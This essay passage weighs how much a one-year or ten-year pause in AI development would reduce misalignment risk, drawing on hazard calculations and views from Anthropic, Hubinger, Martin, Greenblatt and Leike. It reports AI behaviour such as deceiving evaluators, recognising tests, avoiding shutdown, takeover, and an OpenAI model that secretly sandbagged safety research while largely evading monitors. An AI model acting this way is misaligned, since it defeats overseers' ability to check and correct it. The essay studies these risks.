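At the fitted speed, the first year of a pause lowers the risk by about 6 percentage points if it starts at 10%, 36 points if it starts at 75%, and only 8 points if it starts at 99.9%. For the pessimist who starts at 99.9%, the second year lowers it by another 33 points.

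In all three cases, the first year of research removes 64% of the later hazard. But a 99.9% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 6.9. Removing 64% of that leaves about 2.5, which is still a 91% risk. Steady progress therefore looks a lot like a step to a pessimist, as on Yudkowsky's S-shaped curve, even though no single discovery solves the problem.

A one-year pause is most valuable when the starting risk is about 80%. It lowers the risk by at least 20 percentage points for any starting risk between about 34% and 98%, so people can disagree widely about the danger and still agree that a year would help a lot.

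People can't disagree as widely about the speed of research as they can about the difficulty of alignment. If research moves at a tenth of the fitted speed, a one-year pause lowers a starting risk of 75% by less than 4 percentage points, or by about 3 after counting the danger of running existing AIs during the pause. A ten-year pause then achieves only as much as a one-year pause at the fitted speed.

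The last row shows why hidden flaws are a separate problem from slow research. A one-year pause looks nearly worthless in both cases. A ten-year pause lowers the risk from 75% to 39% if research is merely slow, but leaves it above 70% if most of the danger comes from flaws that research can't find. Someone who holds the second belief has more reason to want better methods than a longer pause.

The ten-year figures at the fitted speed are too optimistic to take literally. They are based on the assumption that research on the same AIs never stops being useful, and they leave out the danger of running those AIs for a decade.

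### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how hard alignment is. In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are largely sufficient for alignment, so the main dangers are misuse and the wider effects of AI on society. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system much more intelligent than they are and so should not build one.

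Anthropic also describes a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which people might need to halt AI progress while they work on safety. This scenario is the argument for a long pause. A one-year pause makes the most difference in an intermediate scenario, where researchers know how to make progress but may run out of time. In the optimistic scenario, alignment gives little reason for a pause of any length.

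It is hard to know which scenario we are in. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists, so it wanted people to act as though they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they had sufficient evidence that they were not. Following this advice would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue AI development.

### From a steam engine to an impossible problem

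Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said alignment might be trivial, impossible, or somewhere in between. It might be about as hard as building a steam engine, running the Apollo programme, or settling P versus NP, an open question about which problems computers can solve efficiently.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, uses Olah's scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). If developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, alignment is at the steam-engine level or below, and Hubinger expects them to succeed. But he thinks alignment could well be at the Apollo level, and that researchers have seen little evidence to rule this out. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

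Olah's scale doesn't translate directly into years. Inventors took about 70 years to get from the first commercial steam pump, patented in 1698, to a steam-powered vehicle. NASA's Apollo programme landed people on the Moon about eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. Apollo was harder, but it had far more people, money and existing science. A ten-year pause might therefore be long enough to solve a problem as hard as Apollo if governments also provide a comparable effort, and one year of that effort would be a useful start.

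### Martin's ten levels

Sammy Martin expanded Olah's comparison in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). Each level describes the methods that would be enough to align transformative AI, AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. The table groups the levels, and its last two columns are inferences from the descriptions, since Martin doesn't estimate what pauses of these lengths would achieve.

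| Level | What would be enough | What one year might achieve | What ten years might achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Ordinary training, or training with feedback from people and AIs | More careful use of known methods | Little more |
| 4–6 | AIs that help people check other AIs, eventually by reading their internal workings | Substantial progress | Quite possibly a solution |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous AIs that people can still contain | A few rounds of experiments | Many rounds |
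| 8 | A theory that predicts how an AI will behave before anyone builds it | Very little | Possibly a solution, if AIs can speed up the theory |
| 9 | A fundamentally different kind of AI | Very little | A start |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible | Postponement | Postponement |

A pause to test existing AIs is most useful if alignment's difficulty is between levels 4 and 7. Above level 3, good behaviour in tests is not enough to show that an AI is aligned, because an AI that understands its situation may have learned to deceive the people who judge it. Above level 7, AIs gain new abilities so suddenly that earlier methods stop working, and people can't safely experiment on them.

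The required level can also rise as AI improves. Martin thought that GPT-4 probably needed methods at level 2 or 3, which developers already had, but that its successor might need level 5. He sees alignment as an effort to keep the methods in use ahead of those required. A short pause could let the methods catch up with the next few models, even if it can't solve alignment for a superintelligence.

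Martin also describes how partial progress can do harm. A method that isn't good enough to align an AI may still make it look aligned, which hides the problem and makes the AI more useful to customers. If the true difficulty is level 8, a year spent perfecting level 3 methods could leave people more confident without making them much safer.

A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment*, adds that alignment is harder to verify at higher levels. The single scale therefore combines all three kinds of difficulty, with higher levels being more dangerous, slower to solve and harder to test. The three plausibly tend to rise together, but someone who reports only "level 6" hasn't said how much a year of research would reduce the risk.

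### From difficulty to government strategy

In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), Martin, Bullock and Katzke combine the levels of alignment difficulty with predictions about when transformative AI will arrive. They compare three strategies: cooperative development, in which national and international rules favour trustworthy developers; strategic advantage, in which the United States and its allies race to build aligned AI first; and a global moratorium, in which countries slow or stop frontier development until it is safer.

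The three researchers favour a moratorium if alignment is very hard and transformative AI is less than about 20 years away. In that case, they call continued development a "suicide race", because it doesn't matter who builds an AI that nobody can control. If alignment is easy and transformative AI is less than five years away, they lean towards strategic advantage. If transformative AI is more than 20 years away, they generally prefer cooperative development, even when alignment is hard, because people would have time for breakthroughs without a moratorium.

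They think a moratorium might be worthwhile if very little time is left, even if alignment is easy or moderately hard, partly because it would reduce misuse and conflict. They also consider it the least likely of the three strategies to be politically achievable.

These recommendations treat the difficulty of alignment as known. A government that thinks alignment is probably easy, but sees a 20% chance that it is very hard, can't simply follow the easy-case advice to race ahead, because doing so might end in extinction if alignment turns out to be very hard.

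### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) how much time people might get with different amounts of political will. His Plan A is separate from the AI Futures Project's proposal of the same name, though both involve about a decade of international cooperation.

- Plan A requires strong international cooperation. It allows about ten years for heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff.
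- In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for focused safety work.
- In Plan C, the leading AI company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety and quickly hands over further work to AIs, even if the handoff is "janky".
- In Plan D, the company has little interest in the problem, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited computing power.
- In Plan E, almost nobody at the company works on the problem, so the priority is to create more political will.

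Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The plans differ in how hard people try as well as in how long AI is delayed, so the gap of 68 percentage points can't be attributed to ten years of delay alone. Under Plan A, governments cooperate and spend heavily on safety, while under Plan E hardly anyone does anything. Greenblatt has written that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try", according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026).

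Gan's equation gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. The fall from 75% to 7% means halving the cumulative hazard just over four times. If ten years of extra time accounted for all of those halvings at a steady rate, a one-year pause would lower a 75% risk by about 11 points. If greater effort accounted for half of them, the pause would lower the risk by only about 5 points.

A bias in the other direction is also possible. Governments might cooperate only after frightening evidence that alignment is hard. Plan A would then tend to happen in more dangerous circumstances, and the gap between the two figures would understate how much the plan helps.

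Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D. That makes sense only if a few months, or even a small team's limited efforts, can make a real difference. The conclusion fits the gradual view, but it doesn't independently measure how much each month is worth.

### If alignment is easy

Some researchers have become much more optimistic. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expected current strategies to be enough.

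Garriga-Alonso's first main reason is that models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they already understand human values fairly well. His second is that developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes, because progress is smooth, models improve fairly slowly during training, and new ones are expensive. He therefore doesn't expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If he is right, developers usually get a second try, and a main premise of the step view is false.

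In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. At the fitted speed, a one-year pause is worth 23 to 28 percentage points under his earlier estimate and 3 to 5 under his later one.

Even a gain of 3 points is well above the roughly 0.75 points needed for a year's delay to break even on a simple count of present lives. But if research is a tenth as fast, the gain falls to between 0.5 and 0.8 points, and the drawbacks of a pause could easily determine whether it is worth having. So even someone who thinks the danger is small has to consider how quickly research would remove it.

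Easy alignment also doesn't guarantee that companies will do the work. Hubinger accepts that developers could fail even at the steam-engine level. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist quoted by Transformer, believes safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. If alignment methods exist but companies may neglect them, rules requiring their use could do more good than a halt.

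### If alignment is hard but manageable

A short pause is worth most here. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Some of that risk may come from other dangers, such as misuse, but if it all came from misalignment, a one-year pause would reduce it by about 15 percentage points at the fitted speed. This fits his view that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

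Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, also thinks researchers can solve alignment but have not done so yet. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports large improvements over six months of 2025. Anthropic measures alignment partly by having one AI put another in tempting situations while a third judges its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, did much better than the models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. Simple changes to the training data often stopped a particular kind of misbehaviour.

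But Leike says his team is still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models do. That will change once models are superhuman, and he calls aligning them an unsolved problem. He hopes roughly human-level AIs will do the research needed to solve it, but worries that faster AI progress might leave them too little time.

Hubinger supports the same plan but gives reasons it may be slow. Human researchers will probably still have to do much of the work when the hardest problems arrive, and they may have to solve some of those problems just to align the AI researchers. If companies are racing, the AIs may not have time to finish.

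These are good reasons to want extra months when AI is near the human level, because it can already do useful research and people can still check much of its work. Neither Leike nor Hubinger argues for a pause in these essays, and people who share their view of the problem could prefer a slowdown.

A commenter on Leike's post adds that using AI models as researchers calls for caution because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different ones. Checking only the difficult judgements isn't enough either, because a model makes small ones throughout its work, such as which results to plot and which patterns to report. A pause gives outside groups time to repeat the work with different models and methods, though they would have to plan to do so.

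### If alignment is very hard

People who think alignment is very hard can reasonably disagree about short pauses. Suppose two pessimists both put the risk at 99.9%, but one expects research to proceed at the fitted speed and the other expects it to be a tenth as fast. The first should want even a one-year pause, because it is worth 8 points and makes a second year worth 33. For the other, one year is worth only 0.1 points and ten years are worth about 8.

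Yudkowsky and MIRI are closer to the second position. On that view, a short pause is worth having mainly if it leads to a longer one or gives researchers time to find ways to work much faster.

Wentworth's pessimism is more about testing, so for him the value of a pause depends mainly on whether researchers use it to develop the mathematical tools he hopes for. A two-year pause in which this work is well funded could be worth more than a ten-year pause in which companies repeat the same tests.

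### If alignment is impossible

If superintelligence is impossible to align and someone builds it after a pause ends, the pause will have delayed the catastrophe but not prevented it, giving people extra years of life. Preventing it would require a lasting ban, and a pause would also be useful for persuading governments to adopt one.

A short pause could still be valuable if it made a lasting ban more likely. If a one-year pause gave a 5% chance of a lasting ban, it would lower the risk by about 5 percentage points without any progress on alignment. Anthropic gives safety research a similar role in its pessimistic scenario, where the main task is to provide evidence that safety methods can't work and to warn the world.

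### When people are unsure which case they are in

Most people should give some weight to several of these possibilities. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that the starting risk is 10%, a 50% chance that it is 75%, and a 20% chance that it is 99.9%, with research ten times slower in that last case. A one-year pause then lowers the overall risk by about 20 percentage points, and a ten-year pause lowers it by about 42.

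About 90% of the value of either pause comes from the possibility that alignment is moderately hard. If alignment is easy, there is little risk to remove, and if it is very hard, even a ten-year pause removes only a small part of the risk. Anthropic concentrates its safety research on intermediate scenarios for much the same reason. A person can therefore support a short pause without being confident that alignment is moderately hard, as long as they think it is fairly likely.

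### Evidence that should change people's minds

Falling rates of misbehaviour are evidence that alignment is easy, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they would be if alignment were hard. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that results like Leike's have a 90% chance of appearing if it is easy. If they also have a 75% chance of appearing if it is hard, seeing them raises the probability that alignment is easy from 50% to only about 55%. If they have a 10% chance of appearing if it is hard, the probability rises to 90%.

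Optimists therefore need evidence that would be unlikely if alignment were hard, and Leike offers some. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which could make them behave better than usual. His team found and removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests. The model then became both less aware of tests and less misaligned. If it had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, one might have expected its behaviour to get worse.

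Hubinger explains what might count on the other side. In early 2024, he listed three ways that training could go badly wrong, and gave each a probability of being catastrophic:

| Possible cause of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Learning to predict large amounts of text | 5–10% |
| Later training that accidentally favours a misaligned character the model has learned to imitate | 10–15% |
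| Extensive training to achieve long-term goals in the real world | 20–25% |

By late 2025, he had lowered the first estimate to 1–5%, because models trained to predict text had remained predictors as they grew. Developers had encountered the second problem only in an easy form, because the misaligned models were bad at hiding their misalignment and often wrote their bad intentions in reasoning that people could read. Developers had barely encountered the third problem, because they had done little of the training that might cause it, such as training an AI to run a business profitably for years. That training would reward the AI for gaining money and influence and for avoiding shutdown.

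Optimists should become more worried if models trained in this way start to hide their goals, especially if people discover it only by accident. The OpenAI model that secretly did worse safety research in 2026 comes close to this, because the company's monitors mostly missed it. The hacking of Hugging Face is weaker evidence of hidden flaws because it was easy to see, but it does show that good results on one generation of models don't guarantee good behaviour in the next.

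Pessimists should become more hopeful if researchers can repeatedly find flaws that other teams have deliberately hidden, using methods that still work on more capable models. Hubinger expects such tests to provide some of the strongest evidence about whether a training method is safe. He also hopes that examining a model's internals will remain useful when its behaviour no longer reveals misalignment. A more capable model may be better at pretending to be aligned in a test, but it isn't clearly better at avoiding thoughts about the pretence.

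The speed of safety research is easier to investigate than the total risk. An independent team could try to defeat a company's safeguards at regular intervals, using new methods each time. At the fitted speed, eight months of safety work should roughly halve the danger, and the team's success rate should fall about as much if it tracks the danger. If the success rate barely changes after a year, a short pause is probably worth much less than in Gan's main scenario.

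Researchers could then try the same safeguards on a stronger model to see how much of the protection carries over. Gan concludes that measuring both how productive safety research is and how well its lessons transfer would make it practical to promise a limit on risk without too long a delay. Companies can start collecting these measurements before any pause begins. Optimists and pessimists should agree in advance which results would change their minds, because almost any result can look encouraging or alarming afterwards.
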